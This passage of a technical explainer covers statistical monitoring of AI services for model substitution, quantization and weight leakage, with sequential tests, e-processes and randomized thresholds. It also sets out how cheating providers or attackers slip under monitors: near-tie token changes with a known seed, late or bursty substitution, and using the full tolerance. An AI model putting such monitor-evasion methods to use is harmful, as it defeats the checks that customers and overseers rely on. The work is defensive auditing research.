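| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
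| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |

An average of 5% is no better than flagging at random, so 100 requests give almost no information about 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral. More requests would help, but slowly. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts needed to detect a small distortion of the token probabilities grows with the inverse square of the distortion's size, as the square-root law predicts.

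Their experiments also contain a shared hardware error. When they compared each of three models with itself on two types of GPU, the rank-based test flagged the honest model in 9%, 6% and 6% of trials, and *Model Equality Testing* did so in 14%, 14% and 8%. A constant difference like this would produce more false alarms if the tests used more answers. Formatting can matter even more. When one service dropped the space at the start of each answer, *Model Equality Testing* flagged it every time, and restoring the space cut the rate to 21%.

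A hidden system prompt is a larger shared disturbance, because it can alter every answer without any change to the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *AgentProv* by ignoring the text and recording which tool the model chooses. Each of their 20 prompt templates offers several tools that do the same job under different names, such as three ways to send an email. The null hypothesis is that the service and the reference choose each tool equally often. The verifier collects 1,000 choices from each, 50 per template, and computes the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies. Shuffling the service and reference labels 1,000 times within each template gives the p-value.

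At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Wang and colleagues also gave each of five models three different system prompts without changing the weights. *AgentProv* wrongly reported a change of model in one of the 15 cases, compared with eight for the rank-based test and ten for *Model Equality Testing*. One error in 15 is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because even if the cases were independent, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound would be 28%. Under a longer prompt from an agent framework, *AgentProv* wrongly rejected two of six models.

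Ignoring the text also discards information that can help detect quantization. *AgentProv* rejected a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B but accepted one of Qwen2.5-7B, while the two text-based tests rejected both. It also missed some partial substitutions. A provider advertising GPT-5.4 passed while sending 60% of requests to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and one advertising GPT-4o passed while sending half to GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues caution that a rejection shows a difference in tool choice but does not prove misconduct.

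All three tests average over every answer, which works well when a provider changes the model for all requests. If only a few requests go to a substitute, most answers are genuine and dilute the difference. *API-TAIL* instead counts the answers with high scores, much as Tukey's statistic counts the results that are significant at one level. This may partly explain why *API-TAIL* did better when 10% of requests went to a substitute.

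## Monitor continuously without accumulating false alarms

In the tests so far, the verifier fixes the sample size in advance. Someone monitoring an AI service would rather check after every answer and flag the provider once the evidence is strong enough. Statisticians call this *optional stopping* because the results determine when the test ends. It invalidates the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test.

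### Why repeated looks flag honest providers

Suppose the verifier collects one score per answer, like those in the standard example. After each answer, it divides the sum of the n scores so far by √n and flags the provider if the result exceeds 2.33. A single check has a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the chance that an honest provider has been flagged at least once rises to about 4% after ten answers, 10% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 22% after 10,000.

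The chance of a false alarm rises slowly because successive looks share most of their data, but it approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold, the old answers hardly affect the combined score, so the provider faces a nearly independent 1% risk of a false accusation. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking a p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

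*SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) simulates an audit of a provider who sends some requests to a cheaper model. In the simulation, a standard formula gives a range for the share of requests affected. If the sample size is fixed in advance, this range should miss the true share about 10% of the time. When the range was recalculated after every answer, up to 300 answers, it missed the true share at some point in up to 70% of runs.

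### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test designed for repeated looks, the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT). After each answer, the verifier multiplies the likelihood ratio so far by the ratio for the new answer. It flags the provider if the product reaches an upper boundary A, clears the provider if the product falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise collects another answer. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald's boundaries are

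A = (1 − β)/α  and  B = β/(1 − α).

The previous section showed that a fixed test needs 2,242 steps to detect a shift of μ = 0.1 in 95% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For the same error rates, the SPRT's thresholds are A = 950 and B ≈ 0.05. Because it stops early when the evidence is clear, the SPRT takes about 1,300 steps on average if the party tampered and about 600 if it was honest. Every run it flags also multiplies the odds of tampering by at least 950, enough to raise a 1% prior to 91%, whereas a run that barely fails the fixed test multiplies them by 31.

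The verifier has to specify the alternative in advance, and a poor choice can make the test miss most tampering. If the verifier specifies a shift of μ and the true shift is δ, the logarithm of the product changes by μ(δ − μ/2) per step on average. When the true shift is half the specified one, the average change is zero, and the test in the example flags only about 30% of cases. When the true shift is smaller still, the product tends to fall, so the test usually clears a party who tampered.

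The lower boundary also suits a one-off audit better than a continuing service, since a provider can start cheating after being cleared. A verifier who wants to keep monitoring can remove the lower boundary and raise the upper one slightly, to 1/α.

### A bet against honesty

The resulting test works like a series of bets. The verifier starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on each answer, choosing the bet before seeing the answer. Each answer multiplies the money by a factor that is never negative. If the provider is honest, the factor's expected value, given everything seen so far, is at most 1, so the verifier can't expect to profit. The running total is an *e-process*, and the verifier flags the provider if it ever reaches 1/α.

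*Ville's inequality* gives the false-alarm guarantee. If Mₙ is the total after n answers, then for an honest provider

P(Mₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose α is 1% and the verifier stops betting as soon as it has 100 units. Bets that are fair at best can't raise its expected money above the 1 unit it started with. If the chance of reaching 100 were more than 1%, those cases alone would bring the expectation above 1. This argument doesn't depend on the number of answers, so the guarantee holds however long the verifier watches and whenever it stops.

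For a worked example, suppose that a certain kind of mismatch occurs in at most 10% of honest answers. The verifier multiplies its money by 2.8 when an answer contains the mismatch and by 0.8 when it doesn't. At an honest rate of 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. Seven answers might go as follows:

| Answer | Mismatch? | Factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.8 | 0.80 |
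| 2 | Yes | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.8 | 6.27 |
| 4 | No | 0.8 | 5.02 |
| 5 | Yes | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| 6 | Yes | 2.8 | 39.3 |
| 7 | Yes | 2.8 | 110 |

With α = 1%, the verifier flags the provider after the seventh answer.

These factors have the form 1 + λ(X − q), where X is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is the honest rate, and λ is the size of the bet, here 2. If tampering raises the mismatch rate to r, the total grows fastest with

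λ = (r − q) / [q(1 − q)].

A bet of λ = 2 is therefore best when the mismatch rate r is 28%, and the total then takes about 36 answers to reach 100. With a much larger bet of λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5 but any other answer halves it, so at the same mismatch rate the total shrinks in the long run.

Unlike the SPRT, an e-process doesn't require a fixed alternative. The verifier can revise its guess about r after every answer, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the next answer. A bad guess slows detection but doesn't increase the risk of falsely accusing an honest provider.

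### A monitor for compromised servers

The October 2026 monitor by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues looks for servers that leak a model's weights by comparing each answer with a seeded replay. Mismatches from honest servers occur mostly where the verifier's top two choices are nearly tied, so the monitor records the *margin* between those choices at each mismatch.

Each answer then gives seven yes-or-no results. The first records whether the answer contains any mismatch, and the other six record whether it contains one with a margin above each of six increasing limits. The first result is nearly useless alone because so many honest answers contain a mismatch. Mismatches with wide margins are much rarer and so more suspicious.

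As described earlier, 125 honest answers set the six limits and another 125 give an upper bound on the honest rate of each event. The monitor runs one e-process for each of the seven events. It estimates the current rate of each event from all past answers and bets using the formula above, with the upper bound as q. If the estimate is below the bound, it bets nothing. It limits each bet so that no single answer can reduce a total by more than half.

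The monitor flags the server when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, so the monitor needs no correction for multiple tests, and nobody has to guess which event an attack will affect. Averaging loses little sensitivity, because even if six totals fall to zero, the seventh triggers the alarm on its own at 1,400. By Ville's inequality, a threshold of 200 limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% if all seven bounds are correct. The chance that any bound is wrong is at most another 0.5%, so the overall limit is 1%.

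Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker on four models. The first didn't know the random seed, so it couldn't tell where an honest server might disagree with the replay. The second knew the seed and changed tokens only at near-ties. It was harder to detect, but even at the highest of the three rates tested, it leaked only a quarter to a third as much per token as the first. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers. The monitor caught the first attacker in every stream, and the table shows how quickly. For the second attacker, the table shows the share of streams flagged.

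| Model | Seed unknown: median answers before flag | Seed known, low leak rate | Seed known, medium rate | Seed known, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Qwen3-32B, the monitor took a median of 85 answers to detect the second attacker at the medium rate and 30 at the high rate. It almost never caught this attacker on OLMoE-1B-7B or Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest answers contained more mismatches at wide margins, which raised the bounds an attack had to exceed. Four models are too few to show that the architecture was responsible. The undetected leaks were slow enough to hinder the theft of a whole model, but they could still carry a small secret.

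No honest stream raised an alarm on any model. When the honest answers were processed in their original order, the highest total was about 1.2, far below 200. The lack of alarms is weaker evidence than 1,000 streams per model might suggest, because all the streams for a model reused the same 250 answers. The main support for the 1% limit is the mathematical argument, which holds only while the calibration still applies.

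For comparison, they also applied a rule that Rinberg and colleagues had proposed for single tokens. The rule calls a token dangerous if it is both implausible under the seed and outside the model's top few choices. Raising an alarm at the first dangerous token flagged at least 98% of honest streams, because rounding on honest servers occasionally affected an unlikely token. It flagged none of the attacks in which the attacker didn't know the seed, since these used only likely tokens. When the attacker knew the seed, it flagged most attacks, but no more often than honest streams. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine tokens over time.

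### Sequential audits for substituted models

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes an audit called IRIS that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor asks the service for random digits or bits. Language models are bad at producing these, and each is bad in its own way, so a classifier trained on known models can score how different an answer looks from the advertised model's. The paper calls answers that score above a limit *tells*, and the auditor counts them.

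The main version of IRIS uses a pilot study of known models to fix the number of queries in advance, so the customer knows the price and can question the plan before the audit begins. But the pilot can underestimate the number needed. One test on 17 models from a commercial gateway aimed to catch 90% of providers who sent 30% of requests to another model. With 112 queries on average, the audit caught 73% and reached its target for only 18% of the model pairs considered feasible. A sequential test, unlike a fixed one, lets the auditor collect more answers when the result falls just short.

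The paper also tested two sequential versions, an SPRT and an e-process, with a false-alarm limit of 5%. It simulated 2,000 streams of at most 200 queries each, with Qwen3-8B as the advertised model. When a substitute wrote 30% of the answers, the e-process detected a model of a different size from the same family after about 28 queries on average and a more distinct model after about 68. It detected each substitute in over 99% of streams. When the substitute wrote every answer, the averages fell to about 8 and 17 queries. The e-process flagged 0.45% of honest streams, and the SPRT flagged 2.35%.

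In the hardest case, where the other source was the same model at a different temperature, the e-process flagged only 0.95% of streams, and the rest reached 200 queries without a verdict. Few flags are desirable here because IRIS treats a temperature change as legitimate, but a substitute that closely resembled the advertised model could go undetected in the same way. An e-process with no lower boundary can never clear a provider, so the auditor should set a maximum number of queries beforehand and report "no verdict" if the evidence is still below the threshold at the end.

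SLICE, the method of Cortinovis and colleagues, is sequential from the start. It runs a separate e-process for every possible share of substituted answers, from 0 to 100%, and rules out a share once its total reaches 10, which corresponds to α = 10%. Ruling out 0% amounts to flagging the provider. To test a given share, the auditor draws ten fresh reference answers from trusted copies of the two models, mixed in that proportion. It scores these and the provider's answer by how strongly they favour a different share, and multiplies the total by

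11 × (score of the provider's answer) / (sum of all 11 scores).

If the share under test is correct, the provider's answer is one of 11 interchangeable answers, so the expected factor is exactly 1. A poor scoring formula makes the test slower but doesn't change this expected value.

They tested SLICE on streams of real answers, some from the advertised model, Qwen3-8B, and some from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. They compared it with their own e-process, which counts IRIS's tells. The table gives the median number of queries needed to rule out honest service when the prompt asked for eight random digits.

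| Method | 10% substituted | 30% substituted |
|---|---|---|
| SLICE | 16 | 5 |
| E-process that counts tells | 73 | 21 |
| SLICE, given the true share | 7 | 2 |

Counting tells discards information about how strongly each answer favours one model, which helps explain the difference. But these two models were unusually easy to distinguish. The larger one answered 73951842 in 29% of cases, while the smaller one answered 0123456789 in 95%, which was not the requested length. SLICE also assumes that every answer comes from one of the two models, and it has little power to detect a third. Its results can't be compared directly with the earlier IRIS results because its false-alarm limit was twice as high.

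### What optional stopping costs

For the shift of μ = 0.1 and a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, an e-process that bets on the correct shift reaches the alarm threshold of 1,000 after about 1,400 tampered steps on average, compared with 2,242 steps for the fixed test. But the number varies widely between runs, and a verifier who wants a 95% chance of detection by a certain date must allow for about 2,800 steps, a quarter more than the fixed test. The fixed test is better if the verifier has only one chance to collect data and has already chosen the sample size.

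Not knowing the alternative can reduce a sequential test's efficiency more than the freedom to stop does. In the SLICE experiment, an auditor who knew the true share of substituted answers needed fewer than half as many queries as one who didn't. Cortinovis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated 1,798 observations to estimate how common stars of different masses are. Their sequential range for one quantity was 0.67 wide, compared with 0.43 for a range designed for a single look. When they had the sequential method bet on the true values, its range narrowed to 0.46. The single-look range missed the truth in 53% of runs when they recalculated it after each observation.

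### Calibration errors accumulate too

An e-process protects honest providers only if its bets are unfavourable when the provider is honest. Suppose the verifier in the worked example assumes an honest mismatch rate of 10%, but the true rate is 12%. With well-chosen bets, the total would then reach 100 after about 2,200 honest answers on average. This error would hardly affect a single test of 100 answers, but continuous monitoring will eventually detect any lasting difference from the baseline, including one caused by the verifier's own mistake.

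This is why Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use an upper bound on each honest rate and add the chance of a wrong bound to the false-alarm limit. If a bound is too low, waiting longer won't correct it and may make a false alarm almost certain. But a cautious bound can let an attacker hide below it, as in the earlier example with a bound of 5.6%. With 1,000 clean calibration answers instead of 125, that bound would fall to 0.7%. After about 200 answers, a monitor with the best bet could then catch an attacker who causes the event in 4% of answers.

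IRIS shows that calibration error can affect some pairs of models much more than others, even in a test with a fixed sample. In its main experiment with 80 queries, the false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% across 218 pairs of models but was 56% for one pair. The worst rates arose where a small sample of honest answers happened to contain no tells, so the test assumed that honest answers never contain them. Using an upper bound on the rate of tells instead reduced the average false-alarm rate to 0.65% and the highest to 39%, but it also lowered the average detection rate from 85% to 78%.

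SLICE avoids estimating an honest rate by drawing ten new reference answers from each model for every query. The reference copies must still behave like an honest provider. If their settings differ from the provider's legitimate settings, evidence will accumulate against an honest provider here as well.

### When tampering starts late

A provider may serve the right model for months before switching to a cheaper one. With a fixed bet, the total falls throughout the honest period and has to recover before the monitor can flag tampering. In the example with μ = 0.1, the logarithm of the total falls by 0.005 per honest answer on average and rises by the same amount per tampered answer. After 10,000 honest answers, the monitor therefore needs about 11,400 tampered ones to raise a flag, compared with 1,400 if the tampering had started at once. A provider could deliberately delay detection by serving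 the right model for a long time first.

The monitor of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoids most of this loss by not betting while the estimated rate is below the bound, but a long honest record still delays it. Because the estimate averages over all past answers, after n honest answers with event rate q₀, tampering at rate r brings the estimate up to the bound q only after

n(q − q₀) / (r − q)

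further answers. Suppose an event occurs in 4% of honest answers, the bound is 13%, which is what five events in 125 calibration answers would give, and tampering raises the rate to 40%. The monitor then places no bet on that event until the tampered answers number about a third of the honest ones. After 10,000 honest answers, more than 3,000 tampered ones would pass first. The experiments didn't reveal this delay, because every attack began with the first answer.

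The remedy is a *change detector*, which starts a new e-process at every answer and adds up the totals. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop this approach, which needs very little computation when every process uses the same factors:

new sum = (old sum + 1) × factor for the latest answer.

Suppose the provider in the worked example gives 20 answers without a mismatch, then six with a mismatch. A single e-process falls to 0.01 over the first 20 answers and then recovers only to 5.6. The sum settles near 4 over the same 20 answers and then climbs to about 2,650. Lorden's older method also starts a new test at every answer, but it flags the provider only when one test reaches the threshold by itself. The sum combines evidence from all the tests, so it reaches the same threshold sooner.

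The sum needs a higher threshold because each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) shows that with a threshold of A, an honest provider triggers a false alarm after at least A answers on average. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first m answers is at most m/A. With a threshold of 2,650, an honest provider therefore has at most a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm within the first 26 answers.

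A long average wait before a false alarm is a weak guarantee by itself, because a rule that flags half of honest providers at the first answer and the rest after two million has an average wait of a million answers. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds a limit on false alarms by each date. The sum of e-processes satisfies such a limit, but a method that controls the average wait can still eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1, as *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) notes.

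The verifier can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving the restarts weights that add up to at most 1. For example, the process that starts at answer s could have weight 1/[s(s + 1)]. Later processes then start at lower values, so they take longer to raise a flag. The next table compares the methods when tampering with μ = 0.1 begins after 10,000 honest answers.

| Method | Threshold | Average delay in answers | Protection for honest providers |
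|---|---|---|---|
| Single e-process | 1,000 | About 11,400 | At most 0.1% ever flagged |
| Weighted restarts | 1,000 | At most about 5,100 | At most 0.1% ever flagged |
| Unweighted restarts | 10 million | At most about 3,200 | At most 0.1% flagged in the first 10,000 answers |

Zhou and colleagues used weighted restarts to search for kinds of questions that an AI system answers badly. The search takes time to find such questions, so early results provide little evidence about them. Restarts made the test more powerful when the auditor also adjusted its bets, but they had little effect when the bets stayed fixed.

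Restarts can also help catch a provider who substitutes a model in bursts, if each burst lasts long enough to raise a flag. A single fixed sample may fall mostly between bursts. In a simulation of IRIS with 80 queries and 30% of answers substituted, the detection rate was 100% when the provider chose a model separately for each answer, but 77% when it switched models in blocks of about 16 answers.

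The choice between weighted and unweighted restarts depends on what follows a flag. If a flag only leads to a closer look, the verifier can accept an occasional false alarm over the years and use unweighted restarts, which detect tampering sooner. If a flag triggers a penalty, weighted restarts are safer, because a provider who stays honest for a decade should not become certain to be penalized.

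## Deal with cheaters who know the threshold

A monitor flags a provider only if enough evidence builds up, so a provider who knows the threshold can try to keep the evidence below it. Publishing the threshold in the contract or the audit plan stops the verifier from adjusting it later, but it also lets a cheater know how much they can deviate without being flagged.

### A tolerance is a budget

A cheater can use more of this budget if it can predict its own score more accurately. In the standard example, a threshold of 3.09 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A cheater that accepts a 1% risk of being flagged, and whose score varies as much as an honest one, can raise its mean score by only 0.76. A cheater that can predict its score exactly can raise it to 3.09, about four times as far.

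Prediction may be easier than the honest baseline suggests, because much of the honest spread can come from differences between deployments, and each provider knows which deployment it uses. A provider whose GPU rounds almost exactly as the verifier's does can discover this privately and then use nearly the whole tolerance for tampering.

A cheater can also use up nearly the full tolerance in every check. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a trainer deviates by 2.9, in the same direction, in each of 1,000 segments. Every segment passes, so choosing segments at random doesn't help. Adding up the signed discrepancies reveals the deviation, because the combined score grows with the square root of the number of segments and would be about 92 here. A tolerance for each segment should therefore come with a limit on the total.

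A tighter tolerance gives a cheater less room to deviate, but rounding errors in honest training limit how tight it can be. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, show that the required acceptance rate for honest updates sets a minimum tolerance, and the permitted acceptance rate for forged updates sets a maximum. If the maximum is below the minimum, no tolerance satisfies both requirements.

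*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes such a case in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, where harmful changes to a model's intermediate values could be as small as ordinary rounding errors. Almost any threshold that caught them would also have flagged many results from honest providers. The paper notes that a provider rarely has time to work out such changes before the customer expects an answer, but it doesn't treat this as a guarantee. It recommends at least 32-bit precision for verified services, although 32-bit numbers take up twice as much memory as 16-bit ones.

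A stricter threshold may not be better, even when it is feasible. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) analyses a data collector who sets an acceptance threshold for results that an adversary may have corrupted. In one example, a cautious designer would set the threshold at 2, but the collector does better at 5. The paper describes the looser threshold as a bribe to the adversary. In another comparison, the best threshold is 4 when the collector's loss grows slowly with the size of the error, but 2, the strictest available, when a different loss is used. A verifier who can refuse bad work and penalize whoever submitted it has less need to loosen the threshold in this way.

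### Scale the tolerance to the update

The original Proof-of-Learning scheme applied one tolerance to the whole training run. Fang and colleagues, who include the scheme's original designers, defeated it with forged records that took less computation to produce than honest training. They trace part of the weakness to the assumption that the error in reproducing a step has the same distribution throughout the run. If some steps are noisier than others, a single tolerance has to cover the noisiest honest step and is too loose for the rest. Updates also vary in size, so a tolerance that is a small fraction of an early update may be larger than a whole update near the end of training.

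The remedy they suggest is to make the tolerance proportional to the update. If *g* is the update that the trainer reports and *g′* is the verifier's own, the verifier accepts the step only when

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the update and α is a constant. A step that left the weights unchanged now fails automatically, because its update has length zero.

The rule also implies that the angle between the two updates is less than 2 arcsin(α/2), which is 60° for α = 1 and 5.7° for α = 0.1. Direction matters because an update that points the opposite way trains the model to do the opposite of what the parties agreed. Noise in honest training is unlikely to reverse an update this way, since training succeeds despite it.

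With α = 1, the rule stopped every attack known at the time, including the new ones. Fang and colleagues don't claim the rule is optimal, because honest noise depends on the trainer's hardware and software and nobody has a precise model of it. This tolerance is still generous, since it accepts an update of the right length that points almost 60° away from the right direction. SciCheck scales its tolerance in a similar way, and one of its tolerances reached 0.84, so scaling alone doesn't make a test strict.

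Scaling can also cause false alarms. Rounding noise may not shrink as fast as the updates, so honest steps may start to fail late in training. The verifier should measure the ratio of noise to update size at several stages of honest runs before choosing α.

### Worst-case bounds and measured thresholds

Rounding errors have a mathematical limit, so a verifier could calculate the tolerance instead of measuring it. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) compares the two approaches for services that run public models on several types of GPU. Its system can check every *operator*, a basic step such as a matrix multiplication. The models studied contain 1,000 to 5,000 operators each.

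The calculated bound relies on the standard for computer arithmetic, IEEE 754, which limits the relative error of each addition or multiplication to a small number *u*. For 32-bit numbers, *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. When a computer adds *n* numbers one after another,

|error| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ ≈ (n − 1)u.

This worst case requires all the rounding errors to reinforce one another. If they are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and the error bound holds with γ ≈ 4u√(n − 1) with a probability of at least 99.93%. For a sum of 4,097 numbers, γ is about 0.00024 in the worst case and 0.000015 in the probabilistic version, which is 16 times smaller.

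The experimenters instead measured thresholds by running 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. For each operator and each pair of GPUs, they recorded the distribution of differences between the two outputs, including the median, the 99th percentile and the maximum. The threshold at each percentile is three times the largest value from any pair of GPUs on any input. An operator fails if its differences exceed the threshold at any percentile. Checking only the maximum would let a cheater raise every number's error to a level that honest computation reaches only occasionally.

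The four models were the image classifier ResNet-152, the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. In the two language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated bounds. Most errors in Qwen3-8B were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while most of the bounds were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². In ResNet-152, both were around 10⁻⁵.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether a cheater could exploit this room. Their attacker had full knowledge of the limits and searched for small changes to the intermediate values that would make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They attacked every model except Stable Diffusion, with 1,250 attempts per model against the measured thresholds and 2,500 against each calculated bound. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

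| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B | Honest inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, worst case | 31% | 0% | 9% | Not reported |
| Calculated, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | Not reported |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 1,000 |

These are averages over five groups of wrong answers, from near rivals of the correct answer to very unlikely ones. In the worst group, 59% of attacks on BERT-large succeeded under the worst-case bound, and 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded under the probabilistic bound. Tripling the measured thresholds still produced no successful attacks, but the attacker came closer. On Qwen3-8B, it closed about 10% of the gap between the original answer and the wrong one, up from about 4%.

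TAO uses both kinds of limit. When someone disputes a result, the two parties narrow the dispute to a single operator. If the provider's output for that operator is outside the calculated bound, the provider loses immediately, because honest rounding could hardly explain it. If the output is inside the bound, a committee repeats the operation and votes using the measured thresholds. These thresholds leave less room for attack than the calculated bound, but they require good calibration and an honest majority on the committee, while the bound requires neither.

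By the rule of three, seeing no flags in 1,000 honest inputs supports only a false-alarm rate below about 0.3%, and only for the types of GPU used to set the thresholds. Yao and colleagues expect honest providers with new hardware or software to trigger some disputes until somebody recalibrates the thresholds. They report no false-alarm rate for the probabilistic bound. Its 99.93% guarantee applies to each sum separately, and a single operator may compute thousands of sums.

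The attack results show only that one search method failed, and a better one might succeed. All the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, so the concern about bfloat16 remains. Each attack on Qwen3-8B also tried to change a single token, whereas a provider generating a long answer can choose among many tokens, including some where two candidates nearly tie and a tiny change is enough to switch them.

Yao and colleagues propose that the parties agree beforehand on a rule for choosing among near-tied candidates, those whose logits are within a set margin of each other. The provider could then not pick whichever candidate suited it, as the attacker who knew the seed did in the experiments on leaking weights. Honest parties would still sometimes disagree, because rounding could put a candidate just inside or outside the margin.

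Their analysis of incentives assumes that a targeted attack costs the provider far more than its fee. This is plausible for a provider who wants to save money, but it fails if a third party pays the provider well to change one important answer.

### Draw the threshold at random

If the verifier draws the threshold at random after the work is finished, a cheater can no longer stay just below it on purpose, because more deviation always raises the chance of being caught.

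Suppose only the size of a discrepancy counts, so honest scores are the absolute values of the scores in the standard example. A cheater chooses its exact deviation, which is also its score, and gains one unit per unit of deviation. If the verifier catches the cheater, it forfeits the gain and incurs a penalty.

A fixed threshold of 4 flags hardly any honest provider but invites a deviation of 4. A fixed threshold of 2 limits the deviation to 2 but flags 4.6% of honest providers. Now let the verifier draw the threshold uniformly from the range between 2 and 4. A deviation of 2 is safe and earns 2. A deviation of 3 has an even chance of passing, so it earns 1.5 on average, minus half the penalty. In general, a deviation *x* in this range earns

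x(4 − x)/2 − penalty × (x − 2)/2,

which falls as *x* rises above 2, even if the penalty is zero. The cheater therefore stops at 2, and the false-alarm rate, averaged over the draw, is only about 0.85%.

| Threshold | Cheater's best deviation | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 4 | 0.006% |
| Fixed at 2.63 | 2.63 | 0.85% |
| Fixed at 2 | 2 | 4.6% |
| Drawn from 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.85% |
| Drawn from 2 to 8, penalty of 4 | 2 | 0.28% |

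The last row shows the effect of a penalty worth *P* units of deviation. The verifier can then widen the range to between 2 and 4 + *P* without tempting the cheater beyond 2, and honest providers face fewer false alarms. The second row shows the effect of drawing the threshold at random. A fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate would allow a deviation of 2.63, so the random draw reduces the deviation a cheater can get away with by about a quarter.

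The random threshold's advantage in the example depends on the assumption that the cheater's score has no noise. If the score instead varies around its deviation as much as an honest score varies around zero, a higher score is always stronger evidence of tampering. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the fixed threshold of 2.63 then catches at least as many cheats as the random one at every size of deviation. For a deviation of 3, the fixed threshold catches 64% and the random one catches 50%. Noise already makes the outcome uncertain for the cheater, and randomizing the threshold only weakens the test. A random threshold is worth considering only when cheaters can predict their scores much better than the honest baseline suggests.

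### What the theorems assume

The best distribution for the draw depends on what a cheater loses when caught. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies attackers who pay a fixed penalty if detected but still keep the reward from the attack. This roughly describes a provider who has saved money by cheating for months before an audit. It does not describe a trainer whose customer pays only after a successful check, or the cheater in the example above.

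They prove that the defender loses nothing by using only rules that compare the attacker's potential reward with a threshold. In equilibrium, the defender usually draws among several thresholds and, apart from those at the ends of the range, gives each one the probability

(reward at this threshold − next lower reward) / cost of detection.

If the attacker loses 10 when detected and the possible rewards rise in steps of 2, each threshold has a probability of 20%. Moving up one step earns the attacker 2 more but adds a 20% risk of losing 10, so the attacker gains nothing on average. When the reward is proportional to the deviation, this rule gives a uniform draw, as in the example.

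The result suggests that a verifier should rank discrepancies by how much a cheater would gain from them, which may differ from how unusual they look. The model assumes a single encounter in which both sides know the honest distribution and each other's payoffs.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) models a "jury" that publishes a randomized rule and commits to it before people decide whether to disguise themselves. Suppose half the applicants for a place are qualified, and the rest can look qualified at a cost equal to half the value of the place. Any non-random rule is right 50% of the time, because it ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. If the jury always accepts applicants who look qualified and accepts each of the others with probability 1/2, unqualified applicants gain nothing by disguising themselves, and accuracy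 rises to 75%.

Their main theorem generalizes this example to decisions based on a single feature, where looking less qualified takes no effort and changing one's appearance in two steps never takes less effort than doing it in one. They measure a rule's efficiency by its accuracy minus the effort qualified people put into manipulation. Some random rule achieves the highest possible efficiency and gives nobody a reason to manipulate, because the chance of acceptance rises too gradually to justify the effort.

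A random rule works only if the jury keeps its promise to use it. Once everyone has stopped manipulating, the jury could classify people more accurately by switching to a fixed rule, and anyone who foresees the switch will start manipulating again. Braverman and Garg prove that the jury has this incentive under any random rule more accurate than the best fixed one.

This seems to contradict Dritsoula and colleagues, who find that randomization is stable without any promise. The difference is that attacks continue in their equilibrium. The attackers imitate ordinary users' most profitable behavior just often enough to make flagging and passing equally bad for the defender, who then has no reason to prefer any one threshold. The same contrast appeared in inspection games, where some cheating persists unless the inspector can commit to a test in advance.

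Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, allow any number of features and draw a new classifier for each case. The best random classifier can't be less accurate than the best fixed one, because a random rule can always pick the same classifier. They prove that it is strictly more accurate if the best fixed classifier still makes some errors and there are two equally good classifiers whose best manipulations are entirely different. Drawing between those two forces a cheater to guess which one to prepare for. A verifier might have two such classifiers, one measuring discrepancy in weights and the other in gradients, but be able to run only one per audit.

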